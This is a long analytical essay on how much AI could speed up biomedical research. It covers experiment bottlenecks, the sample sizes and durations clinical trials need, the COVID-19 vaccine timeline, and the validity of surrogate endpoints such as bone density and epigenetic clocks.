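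The supplement also compares software, which engineers change and test constantly, with space probes, which they pack with as many instruments as possible because each launch is so expensive. Medical researchers can likewise measure more in a trial than they currently need and freeze blood samples. If someone thinks of a new explanation five years later, researchers may already have the samples they need to test it. This is probably the best way to handle explanations that aren't on anyone's list, although it only works if the samples contain the right evidence.

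Most of these methods work in medicine, and several are already in use. They save the most time when researchers are choosing among known possibilities, and the least when researchers want to know what a new substance does to a person over several years.

### Relativity and the genome

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They write that no one tested the theory on new data for eight years, until astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight during the eclipse of May 1919. They add that this delay didn't slow science, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

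They are right about Mercury, but the eight years are misleading. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, according to a University of Pittsburgh account of his work, only three and a half years before the eclipse. Eight years is about right if one counts from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction of how much light would bend. Adam Brown, a physicist who leads an AI team at Google DeepMind, said on the Dwarkesh podcast in 2026 that this prediction was only half the correct amount. Clouds spoiled one expedition to measure the bending, and the First World War stopped another. By 1919 Einstein had found the mistake himself.

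This story supports both sides. Einstein corrected the error by reasoning, without any new measurement of starlight, and a faster mind could have done it sooner. But for several years one of the best physicists in history had a convincing argument for the wrong number, and a successful expedition would have exposed the mistake.

Brown also calls relativity an extreme case that isn't typical of physics. Einstein could get so far because a few well-established facts left few possible theories. Brown suggests that many copies of an AI could explore all the options in a case like that. But he says scientists often have to do the experiment in other areas, such as the physics of solids and liquids. Biology looks more like those areas. Even in *E. coli*, the most thoroughly studied microbe, hundreds of genes have unknown functions.

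Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, as an example of clever people working around bottlenecks. They say that it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, after researchers used better methods to map most of the genome in the last two years. They are right about the budget and the finishing date, but the fastest progress came earlier. Between March 1999 and June 2000, the share of the genome that researchers had at least roughly sequenced rose from about 10% to 90%. Researchers didn't fill in the last 8% or so until 2022.

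The Human Genome Project could go from 10% to 90% of the genome sequenced in 15 months partly because unusually few of its steps had to wait for earlier ones. Laboratories could read different stretches of DNA at the same time, so adding machines sped up the work. The price of sequencing one genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. Working out what the sequence means has gone much more slowly, and McCarty argues that doing so will require better ways of measuring what happens inside cells.

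### When the data don't contain the answer

Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in a short story, where he wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that two apples do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder, so no analysis of the video could reveal the attraction. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal also notes that more data doesn't help if it is the wrong data, just as a better camera doesn't help in a dark room with the lens cap on.

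titotal accepts that a real AI would have far more to go on than three frames, and that it could find the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same experimental results. Yudkowsky and Soares, for their part, only claim in the supplement that existing data is *sometimes* enough. So the disagreement is really about how often that is true.

Existing medical data sometimes can't show which of two explanations is right. Suppose every patient who took a certain drug also started a new diet, and all of them got better. The records fit the theory that the drug works and the diet doesn't, but they fit the reverse equally well. Finding out which is right requires an experiment or data on patients who changed only one of the two. A superintelligence might know enough biology to guess which is more likely, but that guess would rely on other data, and ultimately on other experiments.

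Biologists often know too little to guess how an experiment will turn out. According to McCarty, the only reliable way to find out in 2024 whether a given plant gene would make a working protein in *E. coli* was to try it. When scientists deleted a gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the mice died soon after birth, while the rest survived and looked normal. Knowing that the gene was deleted is therefore not enough to predict whether a mouse will survive, and the missing information may be something nobody has measured.

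### How fast laboratories can go

Some of the clearest results from automation so far are increases in the number of experiments per round. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to look for cheaper ways of making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. The system cut the cost of making the protein by 40%. It tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, or about 6,000 per round, far more than a person could test by hand, but the serial depth was still six.

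AI can also shorten the gaps between rounds. In 2025, FutureHouse reported that its AI system Robin had identified ripasudil, an existing eye drug, as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin chose the experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. The project took about two and a half months from idea to finished paper. Its experiments used only cells in a dish, where each experiment takes days.

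Robots are worse at noticing unexpected problems. Rodriques thinks people will remain closely involved until a robot can pick up a dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there. Better cameras and AI may solve that problem fairly soon, but they won't make cells grow faster.

*E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, and human cells about once a day. Growing a billion cells from a single one takes 30 doublings, which is 10 hours for *E. coli* and a month for human cells. Scientists often use bacteria just to copy DNA, as one step in a process that takes up to a week. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* for this step with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or finding ways to copy the DNA without living cells. He estimates that this kind of change could save a day or two per experiment.

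Switching organisms only helps when the cells are a tool rather than the thing being studied. To learn how human lung cells respond to a drug, researchers need human lung cells or something that reliably behaves like them. Experiments on animals take even longer. A mouse is pregnant for about three weeks and its young need at least six more to mature, so breeding three generations takes about half a year. Mice live for two to three years, so testing whether a drug makes them live longer takes about that long, unless an earlier measurement can reliably predict the result.

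## What a clinical trial has to show, and how long that takes

Testing a drug in people takes a median of 10 years by IQVIA's count. In February 2026, Amodei and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel briefly discussed how much time could be saved if the drugs being tested were better. In the interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel pointed out that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". Patel then said to suppose that they took a year, and Amodei didn't dispute the figure. Teslo's reply, published the same month, attributes the one-year figure to Amodei. Amodei didn't say it in the interview, but his 2024 essay gives a similar figure of about a year for a drug from start to finish.

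Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the delay in clinical trials, but thinks a lot of it comes from having to evaluate drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. When a drug works very well, they need fewer patients, and regulators approve it more easily.

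Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. AI might raise the chance of success, but however good the drug is, recruiting 1,000 patients at 10 hospitals takes time, and so does waiting for the drug to act and for side effects to develop.

She is right that a higher chance of success doesn't shorten a trial, although it can shorten the wait for a drug that works. But Amodei's argument depends on a third quantity, the *effect size*, which is how much a drug changes an outcome relative to the ordinary variation between patients. A drug that is almost certain to work can still have a small effect, and measuring a small effect takes a large trial.

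### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose people with the lung-scarring disease lose an average of 200 millilitres of lung capacity a year, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much patients vary) of 250 millilitres. A drug that slows the loss by a quarter saves the average patient 50 millilitres a year, so its effect size, d, is 50/250 = 0.2. A drug that stops the loss completely saves 200 millilitres, so its effect size is 0.8.

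The number of patients needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms. If the drug does nothing, the trial has only a 5% chance of finding a difference between the groups. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if there is one. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, proposed the round number 16 for crude estimates.

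By this rule, the weak drug needs 400 patients per group and the strong one needs 25. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of patients, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. More careful formulas barely change the numbers. The CBU statistics Wiki's *A quick guide to choice of sample sizes for Cohen's effect sizes*, for example, adds two patients to each group.

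If the company can recruit 40 patients a month, it needs 20 months to find 800 people for the weak drug, but less than six weeks to find 50 for the strong one. In both trials, each patient still takes the drug for a year.

A strong drug can shorten that year too, if the company recruits more people. After three months, untreated patients have lost only about 50 millilitres. If the variation is still 250 millilitres, a drug that stops the loss has an effect size of 0.2 at that point, and 400 patients per group are enough to detect it. The company could therefore test the strong drug on 50 patients for a year or on 800 for three months. (Patients would probably vary less after three months, so it might need fewer than 800.)

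The length of a trial depends partly on how well the drug works, but a more effective drug shortens the trial only if it starts working quickly. Even then, if the drug stops a disease without reversing the damage, the difference between treated and untreated patients can't grow faster than the untreated patients get worse.

### Trials that count deaths

When researchers want to know whether a drug helps people live longer, what matters most is how many patients die during the trial. They compare the groups using the *hazard ratio*, which is the risk of dying at any given moment in the treated group divided by the same risk in the control group. At a hazard ratio of 0.8, treated patients die at 80% of the usual rate. With groups of equal size and the same error limits as before, a formula named after the statistician David Schoenfeld gives

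deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)² ≈ 31.4 / (ln HR)²

where HR is the hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. The same formula works for other events, such as heart attacks or fractures. The number of patients depends on how often the event happens:

| Hazard ratio | Deaths needed | Patients for a one-year trial if 5% of controls die | Patients if 20% of controls die |
|---|---|---|---|
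| 0.8 | 630 | 14,000 | 3,500 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 3,000 | 750 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 1,100 | 270 |

A company can also follow fewer patients for longer. *An approach to trial design and analysis* gives almost the same number of events, 632, for a hazard ratio of 0.8, but the trial needs only 931 patients because about two thirds of them have an event before it ends.

Researchers can get the event rate wrong. *Phase angle as a prognostic nutritional marker for survival* compared two groups of patients with a cancer of the upper throat to see whether an electrical measurement of the body predicts who dies. The researchers calculated that they needed 37 deaths. They expected 15% of patients to die within five years, so they needed to enroll 247 people. They enrolled 380 to be safe, but only 27 had died after five years.

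A few drugs have had effects so large that researchers could show they worked without completing the usual trials. Jacob Trefethen, who has funded medical research at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Saloni Dattani, who writes about the history of medicine, give two examples in *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*. In a trial of AZT, the first HIV drug, 19 patients died in the placebo group and one in the treated group, so researchers ended it early. If AZT had done nothing, a split that uneven would happen about once in 25,000 trials. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987, about 20 months after the first patient took it. Gleevec, a leukaemia drug, did so well in Phase 2 that the FDA approved it before Phase 3 had reported. That approval came in May 2001, a little under three years after the first patient took the drug.

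These are far quicker than the usual 10 years, though each drug still took more than a year. Both also treated diseases in which results came fast. Many AIDS patients in the 1980s died within months, and doctors could see from blood tests within weeks that Gleevec was working.

A reader who commented on Teslo's essay at Asimov Press argued that nobody needs 15 years of studies if every patient is perfectly healthy, in every way doctors can measure, a few months after taking an AI-designed drug. This is a good argument when patients are already very ill, and the AZT trial is a milder example of it.

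But the early result may not last. A trial stopped in 1989, after an average of about a year of follow-up, found that AZT slowed the disease in people with HIV who didn't yet have symptoms. A later trial followed similar patients for three years, and those who started AZT straight away lived no longer than those who waited until they were ill, probably because the virus had become resistant. AZT never made anyone perfectly healthy, and a true cure might well last, but researchers would still have to wait to find out.

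The reader's argument also doesn't work for preventive drugs. People in both groups start out healthy, so the trial has to run until enough of them fall ill.

### Osteoporosis

Osteoporosis makes bones fragile, mostly in women after the menopause. Teslo uses it to argue that trials can stay slow even when the drugs usually work. It has an unusually good animal model, because rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after the menopause and respond similarly to drugs. As a result, 83.7% of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

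The trials are so large because few people break a bone in any given year. In the main trial of denosumab, a drug the FDA approved in 2010, 1.2% of the women on placebo broke a hip within three years, compared with 0.7% of those on the drug. That is a hazard ratio of about 0.6, so a trial needs 120 hip fractures to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An average of 0.95% of the women across the two groups broke a hip, so a three-year trial would need about 12,600 women (120/0.0095), well within Teslo's range. The real trial had about 7,900 and only narrowly detected the difference in hip fractures, but its main aim was to measure spine fractures, which are more common.

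A much better drug would need a much smaller trial. If it prevented 80% of hip fractures, about 12 fractures would be enough, although the formula is unreliable for such small numbers. That would take about 1,700 women over three years, or 12,600 women over five months if the drug worked from the first day. Osteoporosis shows that trials can be slow even when researchers can predict which drugs will work, but trials of drugs with much larger effects might not be.

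Better treatments also make later trials harder. Trials often have to compare new drugs with existing ones, because doctors can't leave women at high risk untreated. If the control group took denosumab, only 0.7% of them would break a hip in three years. A trial of a new drug that prevented 80% of those fractures would need about 2,900 women instead of 1,700. If AI produces a series of good drugs for the same disease, each will be harder to improve on than the last.

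Teslo says that only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, and blames the cost of trials. She cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment in it by 7 to 23%. Cheap generic drugs for osteoporosis have probably discouraged investors too. But if she is partly right, companies with a choice of good AI-designed drugs will develop those for diseases with quick trials before those for ageing and diseases with slow trials. If bone density predicts fractures well enough, accepting it in place of fractures as the measure of whether a drug works would shorten osteoporosis trials.

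### Rare and late harms

A large benefit makes it easier to show that a drug works, but no easier to show that it is safe. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 in 1,000 people who take it. The chance that none of 3,000 patients gets it is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So if none of 3,000 patients has liver failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the drug causes it in fewer than 1 in 1,000. More generally, if n patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm is probably below 3 in n.

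The average Phase 3 trial in Sertkaya and colleagues' data has 630 people. If half of them take the drug and none of that half has a particular side effect, the side effect could still affect about 1 in 105 patients. In the small trial of the strong lung drug, only 25 people take it, so a side effect that affects one patient in ten has a 7% chance of not appearing.

Liver failure is rare enough that doctors can notice a few cases. When a drug makes a common illness slightly more common, researchers have to compare how often it occurs in people who take the drug and people who don't. Merck tested odanacatib, an osteoporosis drug, in a trial with about 16,000 women. The drug reduced hip fractures by almost half, and Merck decided in 2012 to end the trial early because the benefit was clear. But longer follow-up confirmed that women on the drug had about a third more strokes, and Merck abandoned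 it in 2016. By Schoenfeld's formula, reliably detecting an increase of that size takes about 400 strokes, more than three times the number of hip fractures needed to detect the denosumab benefit.

A small trial also shows little about who benefits. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) notes that patients differ in age, genes, diet, other illnesses and earlier treatment, and predicts that companies will push for shorter or smaller trials as AI speeds up discovery. Finding out whether a drug works better in men than in women takes about four times as many patients as detecting an average benefit of the same size. That would be only 200 people for the strong lung drug, but 3,200 for the weak one.

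Enrolling more patients in a short trial can't reveal a harm that takes years to develop. Twelve thousand people taking a drug for one month get the same total amount of treatment as 1,000 people taking it for a year, but only the second group can show a problem that begins in the tenth month.

Trefethen hopes that AI will lead to quicker trials when side effects appear soon after treatment, as most vaccine side effects do. Thousands of people could take a promising drug to check its safety without staying in the trial for long. But he struggles to see how AI would help with late harms, such as a daily pill to prevent Alzheimer's that causes brain bleeding two years in. Dattani adds that organs such as the lungs have spare capacity, so a drug could damage them for a long time before anyone noticed. A very good simulation might predict such damage, but researchers would first need to check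 that it predicts late harms correctly, and today they could only do that with drugs that people have already taken for years.

How much this delays a drug depends on who needs it. Someone with a few months to live may reasonably take a drug whose effects after five years are unknown, while a healthy person would want much better evidence before taking a pill every day for decades. Doctors can also manage some dangers once they know about them. Clozapine, an unusually effective schizophrenia drug, was already in use in Europe when doctors discovered that it could destroy patients' white blood cells. Several countries withdrew it after people died, and the FDA approved it only in 1990, on condition that patients had regular blood tests. Better drug design might have avoided this danger, but nobody knew about it until many people had taken the drug.

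According to Trefethen, many practising scientists and drug developers think the main bottlenecks come after discovery. They name toxicity and effects on the wrong targets, the expense of trials, the difficulty of manufacturing new kinds of treatment, and health systems that don't get drugs to the people who need them. Treatments with larger effects would make trials cheaper but wouldn't do much about the other problems.

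### Trials as a source of knowledge

Researchers also run trials to learn how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. Teslo says that small early trials show this, while Phase 3 trials mainly confirm whether the treatment works. Most AI systems for drug development learn from data on cells and animals, which only partly resemble people. She argues that AI won't be able to predict with near certainty which drugs will work until it has far more data from humans. If she is right, improving AI would require more trials, and each round of improvement would take at least as long as a trial.

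If so, these early trials add to the steps that medical research has to do in sequence, and they would remain even if the final trials became a formality. The reader at Asimov Press replies that an AI as clever as the best researchers would by definition need no more data than they do, and might find much faster ways to get it. The first half of this reply is weak, because the best researchers, with all of today's data, still send about nine failures into human trials for every success. An AI that only matched them wouldn't solve the problem. It would have to learn more from the same data or find those faster methods. But Teslo's argument doesn't require each early trial to take years, since small ones are often quick and researchers can run many at once.

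### The COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best example of how fast trials can go. Amodei writes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and arguably should have done it in about two. This is how Moderna's vaccine got there in 2020:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle on the vaccine's design |
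| 16 March | The first volunteer gets a dose |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins |
| 23 October | Moderna finishes enrolling 30,420 volunteers |
| 16 November | First results: 90 cases in the placebo group, 5 in the vaccine group |
| 30 November | Moderna applies to the FDA |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises emergency use |

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took two days to design, though the design drew on years of earlier research into coronaviruses. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved only those two days. Manufacturing and testing took another 11 months, including nine months from the first trial dose to emergency authorisation. Full approval came in January 2022.

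Recruitment took less than three months, compared with the recent median of about 16 months. Dattani explains that people were eager to join, and that infections in the control group added up quickly because the virus was so common. Companies also overlapped the phases, because government money let them start large trials before they had all the results of the small ones.

The FDA's final review took 18 days. Sertkaya and colleagues report an average of 16 months for this stage. FDA staff had begun looking at data and inspecting factories while the trials were still running, so they had less to do once the application arrived.

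The waiting time was harder to shorten. Moderna's volunteers got two doses 28 days apart, and researchers counted only the cases that began at least two weeks after the second dose. So no volunteer could contribute to the main result until six weeks after joining. The FDA also wanted at least half of the volunteers to have two months of follow-up after their last dose, to check for side effects.

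Most vaccine trials don't have a pandemic to speed them up. Trefethen describes a hepatitis C vaccine trial that took six years to find that the vaccine probably didn't work, because researchers had to recruit people at high risk and wait for enough of them to catch the virus. Testing whether a Zika vaccine prevents birth defects could require hundreds of thousands of participants. Dattani suggests deliberately infecting a few hundred volunteers who are not planning to become pregnant, which would avoid the wait for an outbreak. This wouldn't measure birth defects directly, and doing the same with rabies would be unethical.

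If all 30,000 volunteers had received their first dose on the same day, Moderna's trial could have taken the two months that Amodei suggests. At the rate seen in the trial, about 5.65% of the placebo group would have caught COVID-19 in a year, or about 16 people a week in a group of 15,000. Researchers could have started counting cases after six weeks and seen about 33 in the placebo group after eight. With a vaccine that prevented 94% of cases, they would have expected about two in the vaccine group, a difference easily large enough to show that the vaccine worked.

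Moderna would have had to make all the doses in advance and give 15,000 people a vaccine that no human had ever taken. They would have faced more risk than the first volunteers in a normal trial, but a faster result could have saved many lives during the pandemic. A more cautious plan could have tested the vaccine on a few dozen people for several weeks first, and the whole process might then have taken three or four months.

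A two-month trial couldn't have shown how long protection lasts. It also couldn't have reliably detected myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that Dattani says affected about 1 in 100,000 people who had an mRNA vaccine. The real trial was too small to do so either, since the expected number of cases among its 15,000 vaccinated people was 0.15. A trial would need about 300,000 vaccinated people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Doctors recognised the risk in 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccines.

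## Whether early measurements can replace long waits

Instead of waiting for fractures, relapses or deaths, researchers can sometimes use a *surrogate endpoint*, a quicker measurement such as bone density that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Amodei and Teslo both want more surrogate endpoints, but many measurements that look like good surrogates turn out to be useless, and relying on a few of them has led to patients' deaths.

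### What makes a surrogate valid

A surrogate is valid if a treatment's effect on it reliably predicts the treatment's effect on the real outcome. To check this, statisticians need several randomised trials that measured both. For each trial, they plot the effect on the surrogate against the effect on the real outcome, then fit a line through the points. The usual score, R², is the share of the variation in effects on the real outcome that the line accounts for. It is 1 if the surrogate predicts those effects exactly and 0 if it doesn't help predict them.

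An early measurement can replace a long wait only if treatments that improve it also help patients live longer. This is much harder to show than that patients with a better measurement live longer. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer, where some patients take drugs before surgery and the tumour sometimes disappears completely. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those whose tumours disappeared had less than half the risk of relapse or death (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet the treatments that made more tumours disappear were hardly any better at preventing relapses and deaths (R² = 0.03).

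Another breast cancer surrogate, disease-free survival (the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies), was a much better predictor. In eight trials of drugs taken after surgery for tumours with too much of a protein called HER2, the drugs' effects on disease-free survival predicted their effects on overall survival with an R² of 0.85. It takes about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so the surrogate could cut the wait by about half.

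Buyse and colleagues explain how a measurement can predict which patients will do well without predicting which treatments will help. Patients with less aggressive tumours may respond better and live longer, whichever drug they take. A drug can shrink tumours but shorten lives in another way, such as by poisoning another organ. Doctors also react to the measurement. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose tumours haven't disappeared, those patients may live as long as the others.

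In the worst case, a drug improves the surrogate but harms patients. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule this out:

- Patients with a better surrogate measurement do at least as well as others.
- The drug improves the surrogate, or at least doesn't worsen it.
- Among patients with the same surrogate measurement, those who took the drug do at least as well as those who didn't.

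Researchers can check the first condition in existing records and the second in a short trial. To check the third, they need to know what eventually happened to people who took the drug.

### The CAST trial

People whose hearts produce many extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled people with at least six extra beats an hour who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so the treatment had already worked on the surrogate measure, extra beats, in everyone they randomised.

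The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

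*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* explains that international guidelines for drug regulators call for three kinds of evidence for a surrogate. Its link to the real outcome should make biological sense, it should predict that outcome in studies of patients, and trials should show that treatment effects on the surrogate correspond to effects on the outcome. Extra heartbeats met the first two requirements but not the third.

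In 1991 the researchers didn't know why the drugs killed people. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely explanation. Flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart, and in muscle that is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and start a dangerous rhythm. A very good scientist might have suspected this before the trial. But the drugs could plausibly have prevented some deaths and caused others, and it would have been hard to work out the net effect without counting deaths.

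### Twelve years to qualify bone density

Companies used to test osteoporosis drugs by measuring bone density. Then a trial found that fluoride made bones denser but did not prevent fractures, because it changes bone chemistry and makes bone more brittle. Since the mid-1990s, companies have had to run the huge fracture trials that Teslo criticizes.

*Proxy Praxis*, a case study that Teslo worked on for the American think tank IFP, describes the effort to bring back bone density as an early substitute for longer-term results. In 2013, academics started a project called SABRE to pool the results of old trials. Nearly all osteoporosis trials had measured bone density, so the evidence already existed, but it was scattered among companies and universities. Some datasets had changed owners in mergers, and the team had to negotiate legal terms before it could get them.

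The team had analysed the data by 2018. For spine fractures, and for all other fractures taken together, at least one measure of bone density had an R² above 0.65, which researchers often treat as strong. Diastolic blood pressure, a long-established surrogate for strokes, has an R² of only 0.58. Hip fractures were too rare to give a high R², so the team calculated a threshold instead. A drug that raises hip density by at least 3.18% should reduce hip fractures.

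The FDA took another seven years to approve the surrogate. It received the first proposal in 2018, accepted a full plan in 2022 and gave its approval on 19 December 2025. By then the dataset covered 52 trials and more than 160,000 patients, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*.

The project spent none of those 12 years waiting for bones to break. It cost about $2 million, less than 0.5% of what one fracture trial costs. One of its leaders told IFP that more staff would have sped up the data work. AI could probably do that work in weeks, but companies would still have to agree to share their data and the FDA would still have to decide.

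IFP expects trials that use bone density instead of fractures to need only 500 to 1,000 people and take less than 18 months. The time estimate looks too optimistic, because the surrogate the FDA (2025) accepted is the change in hip density after 24 months. Fracture trials take two to five years, so the new surrogate makes trials much less expensive and requires far fewer patients, but may shorten the wait by only a year or two. Even with instant recruitment, such a trial would take two years, twice as long as Amodei allows for a whole drug.

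Odanacatib, the drug that Merck abandoned because of strokes, increased bone density, so it might well have passed such a trial. With only 1,000 women, researchers would have seen far too few strokes to notice the danger.

### Surrogates and investment

Teslo's evidence that quicker trials attract investment comes from Budish, Roin and Williams, in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2013, final version 2015). They argue that companies neglect long projects partly because investors are impatient and partly because patents last a fixed time. Companies usually apply for a patent before trials begin, so a longer trial leaves fewer years to sell the drug without competition.

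The FDA has relied on surrogates in about 92% of its approvals of blood cancer drugs, compared with about half for solid tumours. Teslo reports that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The surrogates may not explain the whole difference, because doctors can also take repeated samples of blood cancers with a needle, which makes them easier to study.

More investment helps patients only if the surrogates are good. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* found that only 12% of blood-cancer trials used overall survival as their main endpoint, compared with 35% for solid tumours, and called this a concern. Williams told SciTechDaily that she and her co-authors recommend surrogates only where mainstream medicine already accepts them. But acceptance doesn't guarantee good evidence. *Confirming Hope*, a proposal from the Federation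 of American Scientists, points out that the FDA's published table of accepted surrogates doesn't show how strong the evidence for each one is. It recommends that the FDA regularly recheck the surrogates and drop those that fail.

### Measuring ageing

Ageing is the hardest case, because a trial that waited for healthy 50-year-olds to die would take decades. The best-known candidate surrogates are *epigenetic clocks*. Cells attach small chemical tags to their DNA, and the pattern of tags changes with age. A clock is a learned model that uses this pattern, usually measured in a blood sample, to estimate "biological age". Researchers trained the first clocks to predict how old people were, and later ones to predict when people would die or how fast they were ageing.

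People whose biological age, as estimated by aging clocks, is higher than their real age tend to become ill and die sooner. But a treatment that lowers the estimate may not make people live longer, just as dyeing grey hair doesn't prolong life even though grey hair also predicts death.

Some treatments change epigenetic clock readings, which is necessary if the clocks are to serve as surrogates. Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026), in *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, collected 51 studies of drugs, diets and other possible ways to slow ageing, and applied 16 clocks to each. Nineteen of the treatments lowered biological age overall and five raised it. After correction for the number of tests, 13 still lowered it and 3 still raised it. These results do not show that people whose clock readings improved will live longer.

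Clocks can also disagree with each other. Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks*, re-examined three studies in which one clock had shown people getting younger. They applied 11 more clocks to the same data, and none confirmed the result. One older clock rated cancer patients as younger after radiotherapy and chemotherapy. Two tests of the same person can differ by 0.9 to 2.4 years. A large trial averages out that noise, but it can't correct a clock that moves in the wrong direction. Borrus and colleagues put more trust in a result when several clocks agree, especially less noisy ones and those trained to predict death or the pace of ageing.

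Nobody has yet shown that a treatment's effect on any of these clocks predicts its effect on how long people live. There is also some reason to doubt that the clocks measure the causes of ageing. *Physiological health Age (PhysAge)* cites a genetic study that looked for DNA sites where the tags seem to affect health or lifespan, and found that no existing clock included significantly more of these sites than expected by chance.

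Amodei guesses that the most important thing needed to double the human lifespan may be "reliable, non-Goodhart-able biomarkers of human aging". Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. This becomes a bigger problem as AI gets better at finding drugs. Suppose an AI tests 100,000 compounds using an ageing clock, a biomarker that estimates biological age. If 100 compounds pass because they slow ageing and 1,000 pass because they change the clock in some other way, only one in eleven of those that pass will be useful. Adding a second clock helps only if it rules out some of those 1,000.

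### Do we already have the data?

According to Transformer, a publication about AI, powerful AI could help validate surrogates that make trials faster, but it would first need data from trials run at today's speed. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of how long a primate lives.

For some diseases, researchers have already run the long trials needed to validate a surrogate. SABRE got all the data it needed from existing osteoporosis trials, and old trials in some other diseases probably also recorded both a good surrogate and the real outcome. AI could search for such trials quickly. It could also combine many measurements into one surrogate, or test new surrogates on frozen blood from trials that finished years ago.

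But validating a surrogate takes many trials as well as many patients. The 11,955 breast cancer patients provide only about a dozen points on the graph. Even the successful analysis of HER2 drugs leaves a lot of uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval for R² of 0.67 to 1.00. Statisticians can get more points by splitting each trial by hospital or country, but this doesn't give them evidence about untested drugs.

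In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asked regulators to set standards now for accepting surrogates and for using AI to validate biomarkers in large datasets. If those datasets are ordinary health records, they will mostly show which patients do well, the same kind of evidence that misled doctors about extra heartbeats. Genetic data may be more useful, because people inherit genes more or less at random and some variants act like a weak drug taken for life.

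A surrogate that works for old drugs may also fail for a new one that acts differently, as bone density did for fluoride. But Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, found that hip density works for drugs with several mechanisms. IFP also argues that fluoride would fail today's animal tests of bone strength and never reach patients. For a newly discovered biomarker, though, researchers would have to generate the data from scratch, which IFP thinks could take several decades under the current system.

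Surrogates can also become less reliable over time. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the tumour grows used to predict overall survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 in 10 trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that this happened because patients whose tumours grew could now get better later treatments. If AI produces new treatments quickly, surrogates may become less reliable sooner.

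Regulators can shorten the wait by approving a drug before anyone has validated the surrogate. The FDA already does this for breast cancer drugs that make tumours disappear, on condition that the company later shows a long-term benefit. Patients get these drugs years earlier, but some may take one that doesn't work.

Once researchers have validated a surrogate, they can also use it for many later drugs. If a cancer needs three rounds of trials, and each takes 13 years to measure survival, the total is 39 years. If the first round includes enough trials to validate a surrogate that takes 6 years to measure, the next two rounds can use it, and the total falls to 25 years.

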